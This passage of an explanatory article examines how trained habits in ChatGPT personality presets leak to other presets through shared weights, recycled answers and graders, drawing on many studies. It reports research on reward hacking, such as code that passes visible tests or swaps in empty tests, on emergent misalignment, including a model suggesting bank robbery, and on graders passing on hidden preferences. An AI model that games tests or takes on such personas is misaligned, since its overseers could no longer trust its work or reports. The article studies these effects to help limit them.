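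Suppose the grader wrongly accepts "37" for 7 × 8 but for no other question. Whenever the model answers "37" to another question, it scores below average, and the update makes "37" less likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, this also makes "37" less likely for 7 × 8, even though it earns a full reward there. If the grader accepts "37" for every question, none of them has this effect.

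Li and colleagues confirmed that sharing weights was responsible by giving each question its own copy of the model. All the copies started from the same weights, and each was trained on its question alone. The hack fraction then rose by only 0.0019 for each doubling of the number of questions that shared a wrong answer, a change indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.0210 in the model with shared weights. When one wrong answer was acceptable for every question, the separate copies kept 96% accuracy.

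#### The effect of the learning rate

The average of 0.160 is less reliable than it looks, because the ten runs it comes from ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median of 0.11 is below the starting value. The result also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The table gives the change in the hack fraction for the model with shared weights, trained with the Adam optimiser.

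| Learning rate | A different wrong answer accepted on each question | The same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

At every learning rate, the widely accepted wrong answer gained more, or lost less, than the narrowly accepted ones. Both kinds became rarer at a learning rate of 0.0003 and more common at 0.01. GRPO with groups of eight gave the same pattern, with a change of −0.103 for narrowly accepted answers and +0.663 for the widely accepted one at the learning rate the researchers selected. When each question had its own table of parameters, the changes for the two kinds of answer never differed by more than 0.006.

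#### What this means for presets

For presets, the useful part of the result is the size of the counter-pressure. The direct effect of each training prompt on a tic is proportional to

gradient similarity × rate of the tic under that prompt × (reward for the tic − average reward under that prompt).

Training under Default therefore makes a tic less common only if Default's grader scores answers with the tic below the average and the model already produces the tic under Default often enough for the grader to score it.

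The first condition may fail because the grader doesn't penalize the tic. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. A grader that marks default answers down for emoji, flattery or poor layout might well give an otherwise good answer full marks with or without the goblin. The last factor is then zero, and default training, however long, leaves the tic as common as the preset's training made it.

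The second condition fails when the tic is rare. Suppose Quirky's grader adds 0.20 for the tic and Default's grader subtracts 0.20. If the tic appears in 0.40% of Quirky answers and 0.005% of Default answers, Quirky's upward push is proportional to 0.0040 × 0.20 = 0.0008 and Default's downward push to 0.00005 × 0.20 = 0.00001. If the gradients are equally similar, the upward push is 80 times as strong, and the developer would need 80 Default questions for every Quirky question to cancel it. Dividing scores by their spread within each group, as GRPO does, doesn't help much. A single answer with the tic in a group of eight Default answers gets a heavily negative advantage, but such a group comes up only about once in 2,500 questions.

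Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the rate matters. In the main set-up, the starting model gave each narrowly accepted wrong answer about 3.3% of the time on the question that accepted it and about 0.5% of the time elsewhere. In another set-up, they first trained the model to give the same wrong answer about equally often on every question, then chose which questions would accept it. This made the counter-pressure much stronger. Even when half the questions accepted the answer, the hack fraction ended 0.069 lower with shared weights than with separate parameters. A preset's tic is more like the wrong answers in the main set-up, because the preset's prompt makes the tic more common where the grader rewards it.

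The researchers also compared two repairs to a grader that accepted both a wrong answer shared across questions and a separate one for each question. One repair removed the shared answer and the other removed all the separate ones, each eliminating 64 errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the separate ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap widened from 8 points to 38. Shared weights did not cause all of the gap, since a version with separate parameters still had one of 6 points. Still, by the same logic, a tic that the graders for five presets all reward deserves attention before five tics that are each rewarded by only one.

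This model differs greatly from a chatbot. The researchers planted its wrong answers, and each was a fixed pair of digits, whereas a chatbot can express the same joke in many ways. The formula for the direct effect also leaves out other influences between questions, such as what the model learns from the correct answers. Predictions based on the direct effect alone got the direction of the combined influence from other questions right for only 70% of the questions tested. The two conditions are good reasons not to rely on default training to remove a tic learned under a preset, but they can't be used to predict how far a particular tic will spread.

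### Answers reused as training data

While the developer is training a preset, a tic spreads to other prompts because they share the same weights. The tic can also reach a model that never had the preset if the developer trains that model on reused answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward for playfulness favours some answers that contain a tic, the tic becomes more common in rollouts, and supervised fine-tuning on those rollouts makes the model still more likely to produce it. OpenAI doesn't say how the creature words got into GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

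Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes an example of such reuse. The company first trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for coding agents and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. To combine them, in what it calls the consolidation stage, it fine-tuned a single model on answers from all three, making four passes through the data. It then ran a light round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals.

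For the two technical specialists, the company kept several correct answers per question and removed only those with degenerate reasoning. For the helpfulness specialist, it also used AI judges and simple rules to score the answers on style, structure and known defects. The helpfulness and safety answers made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because the technical answers contain long reasoning. A developer who counted how often a conversational tic appeared per million tokens in a mixture like this would get a low number, even if the tic were common in the conversational answers.

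Microsoft AI trained one default style, so its report contains no evidence about leakage between presets. But it uses recycled answers in two ways that would carry a preset's tic very effectively. It uses them to transfer what a model has learned to a newer model with different pretraining, and to transfer behavior from one prompt to another. In early training for science and mathematics, the company used a special template to get the model to reason before answering. It later put the resulting answers into its ordinary chat format and fine-tuned on them, so that the model would reason the same way without the template.

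That is useful for reasoning and harmful for a tic. Suppose a developer collects answers in proportion to use, with 2.5% from a preset where the tic's rate is 1.08% and the rest from the default persona, where it is 0.005%. If the developer discards the system prompts and trains on everything as default answers, the tic's rate in the data is

0.025 × 1.08% + 0.975 × 0.005% = 0.032%,

more than six times the old default rate. This happens even if the two prompts have no gradient overlap at all, because the model is now learning the preset's answers as default answers. Keeping the original system prompt with each answer avoids this direct transfer, although the fine-tuning still changes shared weights.

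#### Copying keeps a rate and selection multiplies it

If the developer keeps the same prompts and copies answers at random, the tic should not become more common. A model that learns to imitate its data perfectly gives each answer as often as it appears in the data. If 1% of the answers in the data contain a gremlin, 1% of the new model's answers will too, and repeating the process ten times would still give 1%, apart from sampling error.

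Selection, by contrast, can make a tic more common with each round. Suppose the developer keeps answers with the tic 1.5 times as often as answers without it, perhaps because an AI judge rates them as livelier. Each round then multiplies the odds of the tic by 1.5, so a rate of 1% would rise to 1.49%, then 2.22%, then 3.30%. After twelve rounds, more than half of the answers would contain the tic, even though the ratio stayed at 1.5 throughout.

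Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out the general rule for a model that learns repeatedly from its own selected outputs. A person or judge picks one of *K* candidates, with chances in proportion to e^*r*, where *r* is the candidate's score. Each round multiplies the probability of an output *x* by the average value of

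*K*e^*r*(*x*) / (e^*r*(*x*) + the sum of e^*r* over the other *K* − 1 candidates).

Suppose the tic raises a candidate's score by ln 1.5, or 0.41. In a choice between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the tic wins 60% of the time. The factor for a rare tic depends on how many candidates there are:

| Candidates per question | Growth in one round | Growth in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.73 |
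| 8 | 1.41 | 2.81 |
| Very many | 1.50 | 3.38 |

The 1.5-fold preference has its full effect only when the judge has many candidates to choose from. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in that limit, *t* rounds of selection and retraining have the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β = 1/*t*. A developer who filters answers by style and then fine-tunes on the selected ones is therefore doing a form of reinforcement learning on style. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that if the process continues on selected outputs alone, the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start.

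Adding reference data that the model didn't write slows the tic's growth. Suppose half of each round's data comes from a fixed collection in which 1% of answers have the tic, and half comes from selected answers with a 1.5-fold preference for it. The tic's rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1% = 1.25% after one round and 1.44% after two, and it levels off at about 2%. If more than two thirds of the data came from selected answers, the tic would keep growing until it was no longer rare. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users whose tastes change as they see more of a model's output. Whichever output has an initial advantage eventually takes over if there is no reference data, but with enough reference data the model and its users settle into the same state wherever they start.

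Both analyses are mathematical and assume that each model learns the distribution of its data very well. Ferbach and colleagues' experiments used small synthetic datasets and images. A company that trains language models also changes its data, graders and questions between rounds, so a tic is unlikely to grow by exactly the same factor each time. The more robust conclusion is that the rule for selecting answers matters as much as their source.

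When Microsoft AI reused answers to carry progress from one reasoning run to the next, it found that simple random sampling worked better than several more selective methods, such as choosing the shortest answers. It did restrict the data to correct answers, which would favour a tic only if the tic were more common among them. But it screened the helpfulness specialist's answers for style, so the judges' tastes directly affect which tics are kept. If a judge counted a tic as a defect and kept answers with it half as often as answers without it, the odds of the tic would fall to an eighth of their starting value in three rounds.

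### The grader

OpenAI also mentions reuse in preference data, the comparisons that train a reward model. This reuse can carry a tic from one preset into the reward model. If playful answers with gremlins win 60% of their comparisons against similar answers without them, a reward model fitted to those comparisons will learn to score the answers with gremlins about 0.41 points higher. If a developer then uses that reward model under every preset, gremlins will be rewarded under all of them. The resulting rise in gremlins under Efficient isn't strictly leakage, because the reward model now rewards the tic there too. But it would look the same to users, and removing the original preset's reward would not stop it.

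In that case the tic is visible in the text, and an auditor can find it by comparing the scores of answers with and without it. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studied whether a grader can also pass on a preference that never appears in the answers it scores.

In one experiment, two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, were trained to write lists of invented words or lists of numbers. The grader was a copy of the same model, given a preference for a particular animal, such as elephants, through either a system prompt or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the logarithm of its own probability of writing that list. The model in training produced eight lists per question and learned from these scores with GRPO for 80 steps. Rules prevented it from naming the animals.

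The researchers paired each run with another that started from the same weights and used the same questions, but whose grader preferred a different animal, such as tigers. After training, they measured how likely each model was to name one animal over the other when asked for its favourite. Comparing the two runs removes any effect of training on lists that is the same whichever animal the grader prefers.

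Kim and Choi planned 48 combinations of model, grader type, list type and animal pair, but dropped two because the model too rarely produced valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, including some where the model had written only numbers, the model's preference moved towards its grader's favourite animal by more than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of tests.

The explanation is again the covariance between scores and gradient similarity from the drift formula. A grader that favored an animal gave slightly higher scores to lists of invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, or to lists of larger or smaller numbers. If the gradients for those lists overlapped with the gradient for naming the animal, learning to write the lists also made the animal's name more likely. Where the overlap was close to zero or negative, the preference often failed to transfer.

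#### Removing the difference between graders

To test whether the scores carried the preference, Kim and Choi had both graders score every list and split the reward into two parts:

*r* = *c* + α*s*,

where *c* is the average of the two graders' scores and *s* is half the difference between a run's own grader and the other one. With α = 1, each model receives its own grader's score, as before. With α = 0, both receive the average. In two of the combinations, with eight pairs of runs each, setting α to 0 removed the transfer. The models still changed as much overall and still produced valid lists.

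The test rules out explanations for the difference other than the scores. It was almost certain to succeed if the original effect was real, though, because with α = 0 the two runs get identical rewards and have no systematic reason to diverge. More surprisingly, the difference between graders that caused the effect made up only a few per cent of the variation in the scores. In another test, the researchers replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order, and detected no change in the transfer. A grader can therefore pass on a preference through small changes in ranking that would be hard to see in its average scores.

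The effects were also small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of the two animals by about 7% between the paired runs, and the largest established shift changed it by about 18%. When the researchers had models from 12 of the combinations generate actual answers, the choice of animal appeared to change in two of the 12, but neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

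#### How far this applies to presets

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits closer to those of a preset. One grader in each pair now preferred being rude, harsh or persuasive, and its partner preferred being polite, gentle or neutral. The models still wrote only invented words or numbers. In 6 of 12 combinations, the model's description of its own manner shifted by the end of training, but two of those shifts were away from the grader's preference. The choices implied by the models' answer probabilities moved by at most one percentage point. So a grader's manner can affect a model that has never seen an example of it, but a developer could not rely on the direction of the effect.

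A developer training the Cynical preset might well use a copy of the model as the grader and describe a cynical character in the grader's prompt. That would resemble the experiment, and some of the grader's cynicism might affect answers to questions far from those in training. However, the experiment did not vary the system prompt of the model in training, so it shows only that a trait can spread from one kind of question to another. Any spread from one preset to another would also depend on how much their gradients overlap.

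The effect seems to depend on a close match between the grader and the model. When Kim and Choi used a grader from the other model family, or one with eight billion weights, they detected no transfer in any individual combination. These graders also had preferences that affected their scores, but they favoured different lists, and the gradients from those lists did not align with the trait in the model being trained.

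Most graders for presets also judge answers differently from those in Kim and Choi's study. They check whether an answer fits a written description, whereas Kim and Choi's graders scored a text by how likely they were to have written it themselves. A grader that can give only 0, 1 or 2 leaves many answers tied, which removes much of the ranking that transmitted the preference in the study, though Kim and Choi did not test such a grader. For a preset like Nerdy, whose tic is visible in the answers, shared weights and reused data are more likely explanations for the tic's spread to other presets.

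## Which training prompts confine a habit and which let it spread

How far a habit spreads from one preset to another depends on how much the gradients under the two prompts overlap. A developer choosing between two wordings of the Quirky prompt would struggle to use this overlap to predict which wording will confine habits better, because it differs from answer to answer and nobody knows beforehand which habit the grader will favour. Zhao and colleagues propose a simpler measure that needs only the prompt and the model before training.

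### The Persona Hierarchy Model

The measure comes from a theory called the Persona Hierarchy Model. In this theory, the default persona influences a model's answers under every system prompt, and each prompt adds a local persona on top. According to this theory, a habit spreads when the training prompt mostly brings out the default persona, because training then changes the part that all prompts share. If the prompt brings out a very different persona, training mainly changes the local part, so the habit stays with that prompt.

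The researchers tested the theory on a grid of 120 models fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, endorsing the user's solution, keeping mathematical reasoning short, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The 15 prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", ordinary jobs such as secretary and journalist, and odder characters such as an amnesiac and a homunculus. The playful prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

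For each behaviour, the training answers were the same under every prompt, so differences in spread must come from the prompts or from chance. To make the goblin answers, the researchers had Qwen3-4B respond to varied questions with an instruction to always include the word, and discarded any answer without it. The references are obvious in the results. For example, an answer about the time in Perth includes the phrase "the ancient wisdom of the goblins".

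#### Measuring the distance from the default

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. Zhao and colleagues placed a prompt before 10,000 passages of web text, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each input, and took the average. Averaging removes most of the effect of the individual passages and leaves the effect of the prompt. The distance between prompt *c* and the default is then

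*d*(*c*) = average over layers ℓ of [1 − cos(μ_ℓ(*c*), μ_ℓ(default))],

where μ_ℓ(*c*) is the average hidden state at layer ℓ under prompt *c*, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers used only middle layers, because early layers mostly encode the wording of the prompt and late ones the choice of the next token. In one experiment the playful prompt had a distance of 0.0221, which corresponds to an angle of about 12 degrees. Even this prompt left the model's hidden states close to the default.

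Habits tended to be narrower when the training prompt was farther from the default. Narrowness here is the habit's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The average correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for about half of the variation in narrowness in the first model and a third in the second. The rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few unusual prompts may explain part of the relationship.

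The most ordinary prompt was the least effective at confining habits. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a narrowness of 16.6 points. With the playful prompt, narrowness was 61.9 points. A preset written to sound almost like the default, as Friendly might be, could therefore spread its habits to other presets more than an eccentric one would, although the researchers did not test ChatGPT's presets.

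Zhao and colleagues calculated the correlations separately for each behaviour, and they warn that distance predicts only which training prompts will confine a behaviour better than others. It can't predict how far a particular behaviour will spread. Under the same playful prompt, reward hacking had a narrowness of only 18.5 points.

#### Where in the prompt the habit depends

The researchers also looked for the part of the input that a trained habit depends on. The input begins with a prefix that contains the system prompt and ends with a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. These final tokens are the same under every system prompt. Using activation patching, the researchers ran a trained model but replaced its hidden states at one of these two places, one layer at a time, with the untrained model's hidden states for the same input. If the habit became rarer, the replaced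 states had been contributing to it.

In models with narrow goblin habits, patching the prefix greatly reduced the goblins, while patching the closing tokens had little effect. The model trained under the helpful-assistant prompt showed the opposite pattern. Reward hacking also depended more on the closing tokens in most models, and patching them at layer 16 of the helpful-assistant model cut the reward-hacking rate from 72% to 46%. These results fit the idea of a shared persona and local ones. But the closing tokens come after the system prompt, so their hidden states can carry information from it, and patching the two places doesn't cleanly separate the personas.

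### Changing the distance before training

A correlation across prompts could have other causes, since a strange prompt differs from an ordinary one in many ways. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the model, then trained the habit under the same prompts as before.

In the first experiment, the model was trained to show a behaviour under the default prompt and then under a second prompt. For goblins, this reduced narrowness from 63.5 points to 4.8. The table gives the rates behind such changes, averaged over three choices of the second prompt. Each cell shows the rate under the second prompt, followed by the average rate under other prompts.

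| Training | Mentioning goblins | Endorsing wrong solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the default only | 40.2%, 46.4% | 60.5%, 52.3% | 74.2%, 64.5% |
| Under the second prompt only | 63.8%, 0.4% | 67.1%, 46.1% | 78.0%, 27.0% |
| Under both in turn | 72.8%, 68.0% | 77.5%, 70.8% | 76.8%, 71.0% |

Much of the fall in goblin narrowness occurred because the model already mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under other prompts after the first stage, which made a large gap unlikely. The changes during the second stage are better evidence of how far the habit spread. That stage raised the goblin rate by 32.6 points under its own prompt and by 21.6 under the others, or by 1.38 and 0.90 in log-odds. The leakage, meaning the change under the other prompts as a share of the change under the training prompt, was therefore about 0.65 for goblins, and it was about 0.98 for endorsing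 wrong solutions. These are estimates from averaged rates, but they show that a habit can spread widely even when the later training uses a distinctive prompt.

Training a different behaviour first avoids the problem of a high starting rate. Training the goblin behaviour under the default prompt, then endorsement under another prompt, reduced the narrowness of endorsement from 20.7 points to 7.4. The goblin training also moved the other prompts' hidden states closer to those under the default prompt. All pairs of behaviours became less narrow, though by different amounts.

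#### Teaching the playful prompt to answer like the default

The second experiment deliberately changed the distance. The researchers first trained the model to answer under the playful prompt as it would under the default, using 8,000 passages of web text unrelated to the later behaviours. They then trained each behaviour under the playful prompt. For comparison, they also trained the model to imitate other characters under that prompt. In one control, which didn't involve the playful prompt, they trained a character called Echo to imitate the amnesiac. The last three columns give narrowness in percentage points.

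| First stage | Distance of the playful prompt from the default | Goblins | Endorsing wrong solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Playful imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Playful imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
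| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

The reward hacking result supports the theory well. Once the playful prompt produced nearly default answers, reward hacking trained under it spread completely, which did not happen with the unrelated control. For endorsement, though, even the control cut narrowness by 9.1 points, so part of the 20.4-point fall probably comes from the additional training rather than the change in distance.

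The goblin habit fits the theory less well. Imitating the default removed 94% of the playful prompt's distance, yet goblin narrowness fell only from 61.9 to 51.3. Evidently, the model's goblin mentions still depended on which of the two prompts it was given. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that a habit will spread, and a developer can't tell from distance alone whether it will.

### Why ChatGPT's goblins seem to have spread more

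These results differ from OpenAI's, which showed creature mentions rising by nearly the same proportion during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. The small models were trained under the first sentence of that prompt and mentioned goblins mostly when that sentence was present. There are at least five possible reasons for the difference.

First, OpenAI compared proportional growth, while narrowness compares percentage points, which hide the growth of rare habits. Suppose goblins initially appeared in 0.1% of the small models' answers under the training prompt and 0.01% under the others (these starting rates are invented). Training then raised the rates to 63.8% and 0.4%, changes of 7.5 and 3.7 in log-odds. The leakage would be 0.49, even though a narrowness of 63.4 points makes the habit look almost perfectly confined.

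That narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. An 8-fold rise with the Nerdy prompt and a 7-fold rise without it give a leakage of 0.94. For leakage to be that high, the other prompts would have had to start at about one goblin in 280,000 answers, which seems too rare for a varied set of questions, some of them probably about fantasy. OpenAI's comparison of the finished models, which gives a leakage of only about 0.13 for Default, is easier to reconcile with the small models.

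The training method also differed. Zhao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on answers that all contained the word "goblin", while OpenAI's reward reinforced answers the model itself produced. If a model occasionally uses creature metaphors under every prompt, the habit may come from weights that all the prompts share, and a reward would strengthen those weights. Fine-tuning on answers that always contain the word might instead teach a new rule tied to the prompt. This explanation is plausible but untested.

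Zhao and colleagues ran one experiment with reinforcement learning, in which a faulty grader gave full marks to code that replaced the real test with an empty one. They trained Qwen3-4B under a programmer prompt. After training, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt, 41.8% under the default prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. But reward hacking taught by fine-tuning under the helpful-assistant prompt spread just as completely, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the spread. Training the same goblin habit under the playful prompt by both methods would test this directly.

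Training history is a more plausible explanation. Before OpenAI trained the models in which it measured the spread, it had trained their predecessors extensively as default assistants, and users had seen goblins before the preset existed. In the small models, earlier training under the default prompt made later habits spread more, even when the earlier and later behaviours were unrelated. The analogy is loose, because goblins appeared in almost half of the small models' answers after the first stage of training but were rare in ChatGPT's. Zhao and colleagues also started from models already trained as assistants, so any difference would have to come from the amount or kind of training.

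Reused answers could have spread the goblin habit to ChatGPT's default persona, and nothing similar happened in the small models. Such reuse would help explain the goblins in GPT-5.5. It explains less about the parallel rise, which OpenAI tracked during training, because reused answers would take effect only when the company fine-tuned on them.

Model size may matter too, but the evidence doesn't show in which direction. The goblin habit, when trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, spread slightly more in the eight-billion-parameter Llama (narrowness of 9.6 points) than in the four-billion-parameter Qwen (16.6 points), but those models also come from different companies with different training methods. Of the five reasons, the choice of measure certainly explains some of the gap, and training history probably explains some of the rest.

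### Habits spread to similar characters

The Persona Hierarchy Model predicts how widely a habit will spread, but not which other presets it will reach. In OpenAI's chart, mentions of goblins rose much more under Quirky and Cynical than under Default, and didn't rise under Professional. A theory with only a shared default and separate local personas doesn't explain that ranking, but similarity between the presets might.

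*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested similarity directly, using fiction instead of rewards. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 8,000 short stories about people helping others. In half of the stories the helper was polite and useful, and in the other half the helper had a contrasting manner, such as dismissive. Each kind of helper had its own odd habit when told not to do something. For example, the polite ones started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the insects and birds swapped, in case one was easier to learn.

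When researchers chatted with the trained model as ordinary users and told it not to do something, it showed the polite helper's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive helper's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the pattern reversed. The model had learned both habits and tended to show the habit of whichever character it resembled at the time.

In another set of stories, one helper was sarcastic, ended replies in French and answered in lists. As the researchers added these features to the system prompt one by one, that helper's habit generally became more common and the ordinary helper's became rarer, so partial resemblance had a partial effect. If presets behave in the same way, a tic that the developer rewards under Nerdy should spread to Quirky before Professional, as it did in ChatGPT.

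A developer who judges which presets are alike by reading the prompts could miss some similarities. In one experiment, the helpers differed only in their university, which the stories revealed through details such as a branded cup. The habit of helpers from elite universities appeared in 49.6% of test conversations, compared with 21.7% for the others. However, the stories were artificial, and in a version of the experiment on a model without assistant training, the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed in ordinary text.

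#### Testing which prompts bring a habit back

Hidden states can reveal similarities between prompts that a reader would miss. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice under a prompt describing a malicious assistant. The smaller model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. The researchers then tried many other prompts to see which brought the behaviour back.

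They ranked the prompts by how similar the model's hidden states were to those from training, and compared that ranking with one based on harmful answers. The correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Similarity between the prompts' text correlated less well, at 0.67 and 0.51. For a second habit, writing in capital letters, hidden states gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while text similarity was slightly misleading. The study doesn't establish that similar hidden states cause the habit to return, and its training prompts contained explicit instructions to show the habits, which a preset's prompt wouldn't contain for a tic. Still, a developer could use this method to choose which presets to test first after training Quirky.

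The user's own words can also recreate the training context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes containing poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were harmful. Mixing in harmless recipes had confined the bad behaviour to subjects related to fish without removing it. Similarly, Quirky's tics might appear under Efficient mainly when the user writes in a quirky way, and a test with neutral questions would miss them.

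#### How the wording of the training prompt matters

A preset always uses the same prompt, and that repetition may help confine a habit to the preset. Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that training under a fixed, arbitrary prompt can stop a trait from appearing when that prompt is absent, and that rephrasing the prompt during training weakens this effect. A developer who trains Quirky with many paraphrases of its prompt, so that the preset still works after small edits, may therefore also make its habits spread more to other presets.

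Whether the prompt describes a character or a particular behaviour may also matter. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would then also admit to hidden objectives. A system prompt telling the model to admit errors reduced the spread of honesty to the new task. A prompt describing an uncompromisingly honest character increased the spread in two of four tasks. But a prompt telling the model to be dishonest also increased it in one task, so the wording of a prompt does not reliably control how far a habit spreads.

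### Why dispositions can spread further than words

In the small models, mentions of goblins were easier to confine than reward hacking. When the models were trained under only one distinctive prompt, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers under other prompts, while reward hacking appeared in 27.0%. This may be because a model can learn to use a word as an isolated rule, whereas cutting corners is part of a broader disposition that affects many kinds of answer.

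OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an extreme case of this. OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to give wrong advice on car maintenance. When a user asked that model for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on bad answers in one narrow field makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones.

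To find out why, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's hidden states into simpler components. Each of its 2.1 million components corresponds to a direction in the hidden states, and people can often tell what a component represents from the texts that activate it. The researchers picked the 1,000 components whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then added or subtracted each one while the model answered.

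Ten components had the strongest influence on misbehaviour. The most powerful, which the researchers call the toxic persona, normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models improved their behaviour. So training on car advice had strengthened a character that the model probably learned from its pretraining text, and that character also affected answers about money.

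Several of the other components involve sarcasm, and three of them respond most strongly to chat messages telling the assistant to be sarcastic. Rewarding sarcasm to train the Cynical preset might therefore strengthen components that also make a model give bad advice. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, and they started from wrong advice rather than sarcasm. But *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) also found that training on harmful answers strengthened components for sarcasm in four open models. A developer could check for the effect by counting wrong and harmful answers under the other presets before and after training Cynical.

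The effect also occurs when a model isn't trained to imitate bad answers. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or another character that wasn't ChatGPT. A reward is a single number and carries little information about what kind of character to become, so the researchers suggest that the model already had a representation of such a character and that the reward strengthened it. A reward for nerdiness may similarly strengthen a whole character, including its fondness for goblins.

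Two of their findings are useful for catching and reversing a broad shift. When 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona was already more active even though the model gave no misaligned answers in their test, so this activity could serve as an early warning. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on just 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. This repair may be easier than removing a tic, because the secure code directly opposed the earlier training, whereas ordinary answers without goblins don't necessarily discourage goblins.

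#### When the developer wants the habit to spread

The same tendency can be useful. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with invented conversations that tested these traits, and rewarded answers that displayed them. They gave a second model the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

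The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter test, the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

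Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control of the kind missing from the goblin case. They kept the new conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The trait reward, rather than the conversations alone, was therefore responsible for the spread.

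The experiment mainly shows traits spreading from one subject to another, but in a further test both models were given a system prompt, much like a preset's, to act as a careless medical adviser. The ordinary model's average score on health questions fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful medical adviser helped both about equally. Trained traits can therefore persist under a prompt that calls for the opposite, which is welcome for truthfulness but would be a nuisance if whimsy persisted under the Efficient preset.

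As a side effect, even this deliberate training raised the share of requests in everyday conversations that the model refused at least in part, from 1.5% to 2.7%. These refusals don't account for the other gains, because the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions that both models had answered. But a developer who wants honesty to spread to every preset may find that extra caution spreads too.

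## Limiting leakage through rewards, prompts and data

The surest way to keep a preset from changing the others is to create it with a system prompt alone, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Before designing a reward, the developer should therefore test how well the prompt works on its own, by having the model answer a few hundred varied questions under it and rating the answers against the style description.

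If the ratings also show that the Quirky prompt reliably produces jokes but puts some of them inside code, the model needs training in restraint, and a reward for playfulness would make the problem worse. Efficient and Professional mostly require the model to leave things out, such as emoji and small talk, which a prompt can list exactly. Quirky requires the model to judge when a joke is welcome, which is harder to specify in a prompt, so there is a stronger case for using a reward.

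A prompted personality gives way more easily than a trained one, and later training may weaken it further. The developer would also have to retest the prompt with every new model. But each preset that doesn't need a reward means one less source of leakage.

### Designing the reward

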